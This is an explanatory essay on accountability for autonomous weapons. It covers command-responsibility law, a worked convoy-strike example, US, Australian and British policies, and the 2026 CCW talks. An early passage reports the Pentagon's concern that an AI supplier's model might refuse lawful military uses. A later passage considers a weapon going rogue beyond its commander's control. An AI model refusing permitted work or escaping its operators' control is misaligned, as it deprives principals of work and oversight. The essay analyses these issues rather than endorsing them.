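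The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent, which the government had not shown. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

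The Pentagon's worry about refusals is reasonable, but it applies to other suppliers too. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government could still argue that a company that accepts all lawful uses has less reason to train its model to refuse them. Testing can reduce the uncertainty for either kind of supplier, but it can't rule out a refusal, even after many tests without one.

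It is less clear how much the limit on autonomous warfare interfered with what the Pentagon was doing. In June the Pentagon said that its AI did not autonomously select or strike targets, which suggests that the limit mattered mainly for future weapons. In November Michael complained more broadly that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him and adds that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Michael said that by November the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

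### What outsiders can't see

Public reports seldom establish what a person did in a particular strike. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks much the same whether the pilot steered the drone all the way, marked the truck before losing the link, or only chose the area. An investigator would need records of what the pilot marked, when the link failed and who gave permission. Armies have good reason to keep those records secret, since an enemy could use them to improve its jamming.

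Headlines can leave it unclear whether a person or a machine selected the target. According to a New Scientist headline listed by Glavcom, autonomous drones without a pilot have killed Russian soldiers for the first time. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drones selected the soldiers, or that someone on the ground selected them and the drones flew the rest of the way by themselves.

Official assurances are also too general to show how AI was used in a particular strike. During the Iran war, the American military confirmed using advanced AI tools and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In the same war, a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. The military's statement about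 AI doesn't establish whether software proposed that target or what the officers who approved it had checked. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, investigators could answer similar questions because they had the ship's computer tapes and could interview the crew.

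## The law of command responsibility

The law of war has separate rules for a commander's soldiers and for her weapons. If her soldiers shoot prisoners, a court may convict her under the doctrine of command responsibility for failing to stop or punish them, even if she never ordered or wanted the killings. If she fires a missile, the court judges her own decision to fire, because no one else committed a crime that she failed to prevent. Neither set of rules fits an autonomous weapon well, because it is equipment but selects targets as a soldier might.

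### Duties over people and duties over weapons

Many of the rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 43 defines a side's armed forces as organised forces, groups and units under a command that answers to that side for its subordinates' conduct. These forces must have an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law of armed conflict.

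Article 87 requires states to make their commanders prevent breaches of the law, suppress them where necessary and report them. Commanders must see that their troops know the law. A commander who learns that subordinates have broken it, or are about to, must take steps to stop them and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. These duties cover members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control", a phrase that, on an ordinary reading, does not include a launcher.

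*Article 86* (1977), in the treaty database of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), covers superiors who fail to act. They may be punished if they knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led them to conclude there was one, and did not take all feasible measures within their power against it. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* explains that the system for repressing violations would not be effective without this liability.

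For weapons, the same treaty instead requires a state that develops or acquires a new one to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances (article 36). Article 57 requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

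Articles 43 and 87 rely on interpersonal and institutional control, while articles 36 and 57 rely on the properties of the weapon and the care its users take.

### Čelebići and effective control

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes a commander's failure a ground for conviction. As Public.Law's *Rome Statute* sets out, it applies to military commanders and to people who effectively act as commanders. Prosecutors must prove three main elements:

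- The commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime.
- She knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation.

The best-known judgments on effective control concern Čelebići, a camp in Bosnia where Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Serb prisoners in 1992. Guards killed and tortured prisoners. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled at trial in 1998 and on appeal in 2001. It convicted Zdravko Mucić because he commanded the camp in practice, whatever his formal appointment. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated military activity in the area, because prosecutors had not proved that he controlled the camp.

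The tribunal's judges defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), who cite the Čelebići case as *Mucić*, explain that formal command creates only a presumption of effective control, which evidence can rebut. Influence alone, however strong, does not establish effective control.

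ICC judges later listed signs of effective control in the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia committed crimes in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The signs include the power to issue orders and have them obeyed, to discipline or remove fighters, and to send them into battle or withdraw them. The court convicted Bemba in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. One of their reasons was that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating troops in another country.

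Courts also differ over how much a commander must find out. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a commander "had reason to know", which requires some information that put her on notice. The ICC's "should have known" standard is stricter. A commander who leaves three complaints about a unit unread on her desk could fail either test. One who received no complaints and never asked how the unit was behaving might fail only the ICC's.

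### Can the elements fit a machine?

Buchan and Tsagourias apply the law of command responsibility to autonomous cyber weapons, which are programs that choose and attack targets inside computer networks. They compare such a weapon to a soldier because both work within an organised system of command and control that limits their decisions. In their view, commanders control the weapon by technical means but control soldiers by "interpersonal, physical, or institutional means".

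Most of the signs of control from the Bemba trial also apply to autonomous weapons. A commander can give such a weapon tasks, restrict its targets, watch it, change its instructions and withdraw it. But she may lose effective control if it acts too fast, sends more data than she can read, or works where she can't reach it. For example, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, could not communicate with its operators because the plant's network had no internet connection.

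Whether the commander knew about the crime depends on similar facts. If the weapon reports a target in time for her to recognise it as civilian, a court can infer that she knew the weapon was about to attack it. A court can't easily infer this if the attack follows the report within nanoseconds. Buchan and Tsagourias would not accept ignorance of the technology as an excuse. They think a court could find that she should have known if she had failed to install an available update that made the weapon better at recognising civilian networks, or if she knew that during training it had misidentified one as military.

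A commander's duty to prevent crimes would cover testing an autonomous weapon, limiting the area and time in which it operates, and switching it off. The duty to repress crimes is harder to apply because a machine can't stand trial. But the ICC's trial judges defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining and holding back, so reprogramming the weapon or taking it out of service could count. Buchan and Tsagourias would extend this duty to a new commander who learns what the weapon did under her predecessor. However, international courts have so far refused to convict commanders for crimes committed before they took over.

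The hardest element to apply to a machine is the crime itself. Miller (2025), a philosopher, argues that a machine can't be criminally liable because it has no intentions, only functional states like those of the human immune system. Buchan and Tsagourias consider whether a weapon might meet the statute's definition of knowledge by sensing its surroundings and predicting the results of its actions. They prefer to argue that command responsibility requires only a wrongful act, not a guilty subordinate. In their example, a commander can still be liable for failing to stop a soldier who kills civilians but escapes conviction because of a mental impairment.

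The example shows that either the subordinate or the commander can be guilty when the other is not. It helps less with mistaken targets, which are likely to be the more common problem with autonomous weapons. A pilot who bombs a bus because he reasonably believes it is an army truck has not committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. The harm is the same as in a deliberate attack, and the only difference is what he believed. If a machine has no beliefs, judges can't separate its crimes from its accidents in this way. They would have to examine what the people who prepared and released it believed.

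### Three routes to liability

Prosecutors could treat the strike as the commander's own attack, carried out with a weapon like any missile, and judge the commander's decision to release it. This needs no new law. A delay between the release and the strike does not necessarily break the connection between the commander and the attack. Devitt quotes a 2022 study by Rain Liivoja and colleagues, who argue that a device remains under command if an identifiable person directs it and is accountable for its behaviour.

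The difficulty is proving her state of mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as civilian deaths, she must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted this as virtual certainty, so recklessness, meaning the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, is not enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a lower standard at the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

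**Command responsibility by analogy.** Buchan and Tsagourias take this route, which appeals to prosecutors mainly because its "should have known" test can cover a careless commander. It can also supplement the first route, since article 28 applies "in addition to other grounds" of responsibility, as worded on Public.Law.

But article 28 covers crimes committed by "forces", a word its drafters used for people. Article 22 of the statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. A supporter of the broader reading could reply that article 28 determines who is responsible for a crime, not what counts as one. That reply is arguable, but a defendant would have good reason to insist on the narrower reading.

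The analogy is also least useful in the case that worries people most, when a weapon goes rogue and pursues a goal outside its commander's framework. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that the commander then no longer has effective control, so command responsibility can't arise. They could still fault her earlier decision to release the weapon, because they think a reasonable commander would not release one that she could not control or predict, or had not tested.

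Command responsibility should arguably rarely extend to programmers. A programmer outside the chain of command might count as a commander if he made the final decisions about how a weapon behaves and an officer relied on those decisions without question. Manufacturers would not count as commanders, although they might face claims for compensation.

Under article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for breaking the rules where the case demands it. Victims don't need to show which officer was at fault, but they usually depend on their own government to pursue the claim. Compensation paid by the state may also do little to deter an individual officer.

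Developers can be sued under national law, but American courts protect military contractors from many claims about faulty design if the contractors followed the government's specifications and warned it of dangers they knew about.

In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson rely more on prevention. Both were American officers teaching at the U.S. Naval War College. They argue that existing law and responsible state policy together provide enough command and control for these weapons to be used lawfully. They compare an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines that may choose how to carry out a mission but must stay within its commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the law.

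The comparison omits discipline, since a Marine who breaks those rules can go to prison. Reviews can partly make up for this. If reviewers approve a weapon only for areas without civilian traffic, an officer who uses it beside a busy road can't easily claim she didn't know the danger. But reviewers work months or years before an attack and can't know who will be on the road that day. Armies also seldom publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are.

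### A convoy enters after forty minutes

Suppose a commander believes a valley is empty of civilians. At noon she releases a weapon that will patrol it for two hours and attack army trucks. At 12:40 ten civilian trucks carrying food enter the valley. At 12:55 the weapon misidentifies one as an army truck and destroys it, killing four people.

Her belief at noon could have been based on a drone flight that morning or on a month-old map. She also needed grounds to think the valley would stay empty until two o'clock. If one convoy a day uses the road, at an unpredictable hour, the chance of it arriving in a given two-hour period is 1 in 12, and the chance of it arriving in a given half hour is 1 in 48.

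The weapon's error rate matters as well. If it mistakes one civilian truck in 20 for an army truck, and its errors are independent, the chance that it mistakes at least one of ten is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

At noon, the overall risk was about 3 per cent (40 per cent of 1 in 12). That is far below virtual certainty, so a prosecutor at the ICC would probably fail to prove intent. The prosecutor would have a stronger case under the "should have known" test, especially if the commander knew that food convoys used the road and could have asked the relief agency for its timetable.

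After 12:40 the risk is about 40 per cent, but she may not know it. If an observer reports the convoy at 12:45, she has ten minutes to act. If her link to the weapon works, she can order it to stop. If an enemy has jammed the link, she can try to warn the drivers or ask another unit to shoot the weapon down. Buchan and Tsagourias similarly propose that a commander who can no longer reach a cyber weapon warn the enemy that it is on their network.

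If she has a working link and ignores the report, she breaks her duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Even then, a 40 per cent chance of a mistaken attack may not amount to awareness that deaths "will occur". Prosecutors would also have to show that leaving the weapon on counts as committing the crime, since the statute has few provisions on failures to act apart from article 28. Command responsibility would help them most on this point, if judges accepted the analogy.

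The route that remains depends on which version of the facts a court can prove:

| What happened | Most promising route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| She checked carefully and nobody reported the convoy | Possibly compensation from the state | A reasonable mistake may not break the law at all |
| She knew that convoys used the road but didn't ask when | Her decision to release the weapon | The ICC requires more than recklessness |
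| She heard at 12:45 and could have stopped it | Her own conduct, or command responsibility by analogy | The chance of a mistake was only 40 per cent, and no court has settled the analogy |
| She heard at 12:45 but the link had failed | Her decision to release the weapon | Prosecutors must show what she knew about the link |
| A tester had hidden the error rate from her | Action against the tester or his employer under national law | Her own ignorance may have been reasonable |

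A shorter period of use would not necessarily have saved the convoy. If the weapon had needed a new code every half hour, she would have renewed it at 12:30, ten minutes before the trucks arrived. But the renewal would have given her a reason to check the road again, and she might have seen them coming.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. He reasoned that its programmers could not foresee its actions, its commander could not control them, and the machine could not suffer punishment. Others have since called this problem the "responsibility gap".

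Miller doubts that there is a gap in moral responsibility. He holds leaders and commanders responsible for the harm a weapon does if they used it when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. He illustrates joint responsibility with a drone strike in which a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for his own part and, jointly with the others, for the death.

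His argument is convincing when people knowingly take a serious risk. But a weapon may be used without anyone making a blameworthy decision. In the first version of the convoy case, four people died even though everyone may have acted carefully. Artillery can also kill people without anyone being guilty, so this isn't unique to autonomous weapons.

A more serious gap arises when several people are each slightly careless. A tester accepts the 1-in-20 error rate, an intelligence officer forgets the relief agency's timetable, and the commander chooses two hours because one would mean more paperwork. None of them knows that civilians will die, so none has the intent the ICC normally requires. If the commander had sent a patrol instead of an autonomous weapon, a soldier might have seen the sacks of food and held his fire. If he had seen them and fired anyway, prosecutors would have had an obvious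 suspect.

Miller proposes designing jobs with clear duties to remedy this. An army could appoint an officer to track civilian traffic while the weapon is active, give him the convoy timetable and authorize him to stop the weapon. If he ignored the report at 12:45, investigators would know whose duty it had been to act. This could close much of the gap in military discipline, and national criminal law could punish serious neglect of the duty.

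Holding an officer responsible for these weapons would work only if the officer had real power over them. Devitt warns of the "cooked apple", a sane and well-meaning soldier who is blamed for the failures of a system that left him little knowledge or choice, and whom she doesn't consider responsible. An officer who has to watch 30 weapons over an unreliable link could easily end up in this position, and convicting him would hide the gap in responsibility without closing it.

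### Questions for the first trial

No international court is known to have tried a commander for an autonomous weapon's choice of target, so scholars can show which readings of the law are possible, but not which one judges will adopt. For example, the duty to suspend an attack arises when it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military. If the weapon's camera recorded sacks of food at the target but nobody was watching, judges could hold that nothing became apparent, or that the commander should have arranged for someone to watch.

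They would also have to decide how old her information could be before it was unreasonable to rely on it, and whether a 5 per cent error rate was acceptable in a valley she thought was empty. Courts may answer these questions differently. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the ICC, although the ICRC considers command responsibility binding on all states as customary law. The first case could well come before a national military court, and its judges would depend heavily on the army concerned for the weapon's logs and test results.

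## National rules and United Nations negotiations

No international court has decided how much control a commander must keep over an autonomous weapon, so for now armed forces follow their own governments' rules. These rules affect which weapons an army buys and what an officer must do before switching one on. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

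### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

American officials explained this wording in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. They chose "appropriate" because they thought no single level of judgement suited every weapon and situation. They also distinguished manual control of a weapon from judgement over the use of force, which covers how, when, where and why people use the weapon. On this view, the commander beside the river exercises judgement when she decides to run the launcher from noon until two, and only against aircraft south of the river. She doesn't have to supervise each shot.

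The United States also had a practical reason to avoid a rule requiring constant control. Since 1980 its navy has used Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. When a missile approaches, the crew may have only a few seconds, which is too little time to approve each burst. Approval by a crew also does not guarantee good judgement, as the Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado showed.

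The directive works mainly through reviews. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development starts and again before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, that engineers have tested the weapon realistically and that it can stay within limits on time and area. Weapons that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision don't need this approval, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when there is an urgent military need. The directive is a form of institutional control over the people who design, test and buy weapons, and it doesn't rule out any type of weapon in advance.

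The Pentagon has never specified how much judgement is "appropriate", so one group of officials might insist that an operator have thirty seconds to object, while another might approve a weapon that gives her none. Only the reviews, which the Pentagon doesn't publish, would show which standard officials apply.

### A new doctrine and a 90-day deadline

In April 2026 the American military approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the edition includes a new chapter on the future of targeting. A person now initiates actions, but the chapter describes a future shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. It also states that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

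A forecast in a doctrine doesn't authorise anyone to use such a weapon, and the directive still applied. But officers plan and train from doctrine, so the forecast could influence what they ask for. The document also warns against relying too much on AI and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever tools they use.

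One hope in the doctrine is that AI will check targets by comparing data from several platforms. Suppose two sensors each misidentify one truck in 20. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one truck in 400. But if the second sensor's program starts from the first one's label, both may be wrong about close to one truck in 20.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human "is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive has no such general requirement. The promise covers only decisions the Pentagon considers critical, and officials can drop it without changing any rule.

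In early June President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 6 September at the latest, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. By early December the Pentagon was not known to have published an update, so the 2023 directive was still the latest known public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or revised the policy privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

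If a new version appears, how it treats the senior review may matter more than whether it keeps the phrase about human judgement, because the reviewers have to apply that phrase to an actual weapon. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would presumably buy its weapons under the new rules.

### Australia's layers of control

Australia described its "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks. The system applies controls throughout a weapon's life instead of relying on one person to watch it. Engineers design limits into the weapon, testers and lawyers review it, and the force trains its operators. Commanders then issue orders and rules of engagement, operators apply them, and staff afterwards examine what happened.

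The attraction of such a system is that a fault has to get past many people. Suppose five stages each catch 80 per cent of dangerous faults, and each stage's misses are independent of the others'. The share that gets through all five is:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000

In practice, the stages share assumptions. If the designer, tester, trainer and commander all expect friendly aircraft to stay north of the river, none of them will catch a change of route. Only someone monitoring the launcher while it is switched on can catch the change, and that person needs a way to stop the launcher. Without such a person, the earlier stages have to compensate with tight limits on how long and where it can operate.

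The Australian approach is close to meaningful human command, because people make most of their decisions before the attack. It describes how armies exercise control more accurately than the image of a person pressing a button does. It also spreads responsibility among many people, which can make it harder to identify who should answer for a mistake.

### Britain considers more autonomy

Under a policy published in 2022, Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Involvement" is a looser word than "control", and could mean approving each attack or choosing the type of target before launch.

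In May 2026 Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because its adversaries would not accept the same limits. According to a Greek report of the interview, he insisted that this didn't contradict government policy and that some British missile systems could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes officials as considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. Carns had a point about the policy, since "context-appropriate" involvement could all come before the launch. But the phrase doesn't restrain a minister much, because it allows a human to choose every target and also allows weapons to attack without a human choosing any particular target.

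Britain has since changed government. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, wrote in October that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. A month later Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticised its plans for autonomous targeting and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. These records matter for any rule that depends on context, because a ministry that doesn't know whom its weapons have killed can't judge whether human involvement was adequate. The government is not known to have replaced the 2022 wording, so the change in 2026 is in ministers' stated aims, not in published rules.

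### From a principle to an expert report

In 2019 a group of governmental experts, open to all parties to the CCW, agreed on eleven guiding principles. The United States helped draft them, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. One principle calls on states to ensure accountability by operating these weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The principle doesn't specify what the people in the chain must do.

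In 2023 the parties asked the group to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft called the rolling text and revised it repeatedly. He circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026 and a new version on 3 September, according to documents listed by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, but the report's official adoption date is Friday 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening.

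The report describes an autonomous weapon by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. Before the adoption, the chair clarified a phrase that matters for swarms, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. A "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have picked out, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category, such as tanks, and the machine finds the individual tanks, it still counts as an autonomous weapon. The drones that the brigade sends after a formation of tanks therefore fall clearly within the description once they start searching for any tank in the area.

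Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the agreement but describes the final text as "significantly watered down". Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final text omits earlier references to design and development, ethical considerations, and whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Testers can still check these qualities under national rules, but the final text no longer calls for these checks.

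### Paragraph 36, clause by clause

Paragraph 36 lists ways to exercise control and human judgement over an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, contains an earlier version of the clauses, and delegates argued over them until the last evening. The table gives the December clauses, the form of control each relies on, and the later changes.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Form of control | Later changes |
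|---|---|---|
| People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control | Interpersonal and institutional | Became a clause of its own |
| A human assesses legal obligations, with regard for ethics | Institutional | The reference to ethics disappeared |
| Users can anticipate and control the effects, by limiting target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Institutional if by order, technical if programmed | The chair proposed dropping the number of engagements |
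| The system can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | Technical, with a person who authorises changes | "Material" replaced vaguer terms |
| People can switch the weapon off in time, or it destroys or disables itself | Technical | Still in the draft on 1 September |
| The weapon stays within a perimeter and attacks only military objects | Technical and institutional | The limit on targets had gone by the July draft |

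The chain of command is the only measure that relies directly on relations between people. It covers who gives orders, who reports and who is responsible for the result. Like the 2019 principle, it does not specify what the weapon may do.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the sharpest argument of the final week, which was about when the human assessment should take place. The chair proposed opening the paragraph with wording that let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the use would comply with the law. Norway objected that this made a decision before activation sound sufficient. It wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements, including any new judgement that changing circumstances required.

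Singapore considered a similar Irish proposal impossible to apply to air defence, because threats arrive within seconds and no human could intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that it wasn't asking for constant control, only that people be able to apply a legal judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one.

In the food convoy case, a careful decision at noon could satisfy the chair's version of the paragraph. Norway's version would require a new judgement after the observer's report at 12:45, and a working way for the commander to act on it. Pakistan's delegate made the same distinction in general terms when he called care a standard of conduct and capacity an ability to act. Norway's version is more demanding, but it better matches the existing duty to take constant care.

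To apply the third measure, an officer can order her crew to switch the weapon off after two hours, or a programmer can make it switch itself off. Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross wanted to keep the limit on the number of engagements, although the chair treated it as part of the "scale" of an operation. Unlike limits on time and area, this limit can give people a chance to catch a mistake between attacks. A weapon that mistakes food trucks for army trucks and attacks one every ten minutes could destroy 12 in two hours. If it had to stop for approval after two attacks, somebody would have a chance to notice the mistake before the third.

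The clause on mission parameters concerns how much a machine may adjust them by itself. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law of war, because a system might lawfully update itself within set limits. Türkiye accepted the clause on the understanding that a weapon could still act autonomously within parameters that a person had authorised. Under Türkiye's reading, a launcher could redraw its boundary from each day's flight routes if someone had approved the method. The clause would then keep the machine within its permission but would not require anyone to check whether that permission still made sense.

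Under the December draft's clause on deactivation, a state can either make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or build the weapon to destroy or disable itself. A drone beyond radio range can therefore comply with the clause if it shuts itself down after an hour, even though nobody could stop it during that hour.

States also disagreed about whether they had to adopt the measures. Israel regarded them as examples of practical tools and said that others, including the United States and South Korea, did too. The Red Cross considered all of them necessary, with details that vary by weapon. The chair's wording, which Norway called "quite clever", made the measures neither clearly mandatory nor clearly optional. This allowed both sides to accept the paragraph but postponed their disagreement.

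### Where to put the word "human"

The December draft words the 2019 phrase in two ways. Its list of control measures refers to "a responsible chain of command and control", while its section on accountability keeps the older "chain of human command and control". Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, responded in March that such chains "will and must always be human". Greece asked for a "human chain of command and control", and Armenia praised the draft of 3 September for retaining one.

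The word "human" would add nothing for an ordinary army unit, since everyone in its chain of command is a person. It matters when software passes on orders or assigns tasks. Suppose a commander gives a mission to a program, which divides it among 40 drones and decides which ones attack. A state could describe the program as a link in the chain of command. Adding "human" before "chain" would rule out that description, and the program would be a tool for which the commander is responsible.

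States also disagreed when the chair changed the phrase "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel preferred the new order because the old one suggested continuous human control over the weapon. Britain supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state applies to its forces and equipment. Pakistan objected that the new phrase might suggest that a machine could control itself. Its delegate pointed out that people set the area, the duration and the targets, and that no other actor would do so.

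Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. A stored boundary controls a launcher without anyone present, as Britain's argument implies, but somebody had to choose the boundary, as Pakistan's implies. The risk in the British wording is that a state could cite a technical limit as "control" without showing who is responsible for keeping it up to date. Norway was very sceptical of the new order but willing to consider it if the paragraphs as a whole kept the essence of human control. The adopted report uses the new order.

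### Who wants a treaty

The United States opposes fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control" and has long preferred its own wording, which refers to judgement. During the talks it proposed that people put their judgements into effect through direct or indirect control, including steps taken before they use the weapon. This approach would fit both its directive and weapons like Phalanx.

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that existing international law fully applies and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's view that human control is important but that each state should choose the methods. Under this position, a state could call almost any arrangement human control.

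Türkiye joined the consensus in September with a detailed list of reservations. It did not accept that the report created legal duties or required constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Türkiye reads the word "must" in the text as a reminder of obligations that each state already has. It has fewer of these obligations than states that have joined Additional Protocol I, which it has not.

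The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty but doesn't insist that a person control the weapon directly. Its delegate argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to the text. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine might attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The second would limit the remaining weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the afternoon, but a warship is very unlikely to become a civilian object that quickly.

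Stop Killer Robots makes similar demands. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the campaign wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. These bans would go beyond paragraph 36, under which a state could still use an autonomous weapon against soldiers if it observed the limits.

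By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee. A state can vote for a general resolution and still dislike the draft in Geneva, so the two figures measure different things.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

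The CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations and wanted to finish them within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian. The same account mentions an American proposal to take five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch answered that countries can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

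Russia led the opposition. Diplomats told The Guardian that its delegates deliberately delayed the talks and did not act in good faith, whereas the Americans looked for a compromise. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the newspaper's report, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also preferred a non-binding agreement. China and Ukraine were among those that supported or were open to a new protocol. Since several other arms producers also had reservations, Russia's tactics explain the immediate failure better than they explain the lack of a treaty.

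The conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Anews reports that the group can also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. "Elaborate" commits the parties to work on a text but not to negotiate a treaty, so the result could be anything from a protocol to a political declaration.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The conference fell short of that target, but the parties previously had no mandate to prepare an instrument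 of any kind.

Because the CCW works by consensus, one government can block what the other 127 want. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They could then write stricter rules, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons might not join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban on cluster munitions. If supporters stay in the CCW, all three countries remain in the negotiations, but each has a veto until the mandate runs out in 2028.
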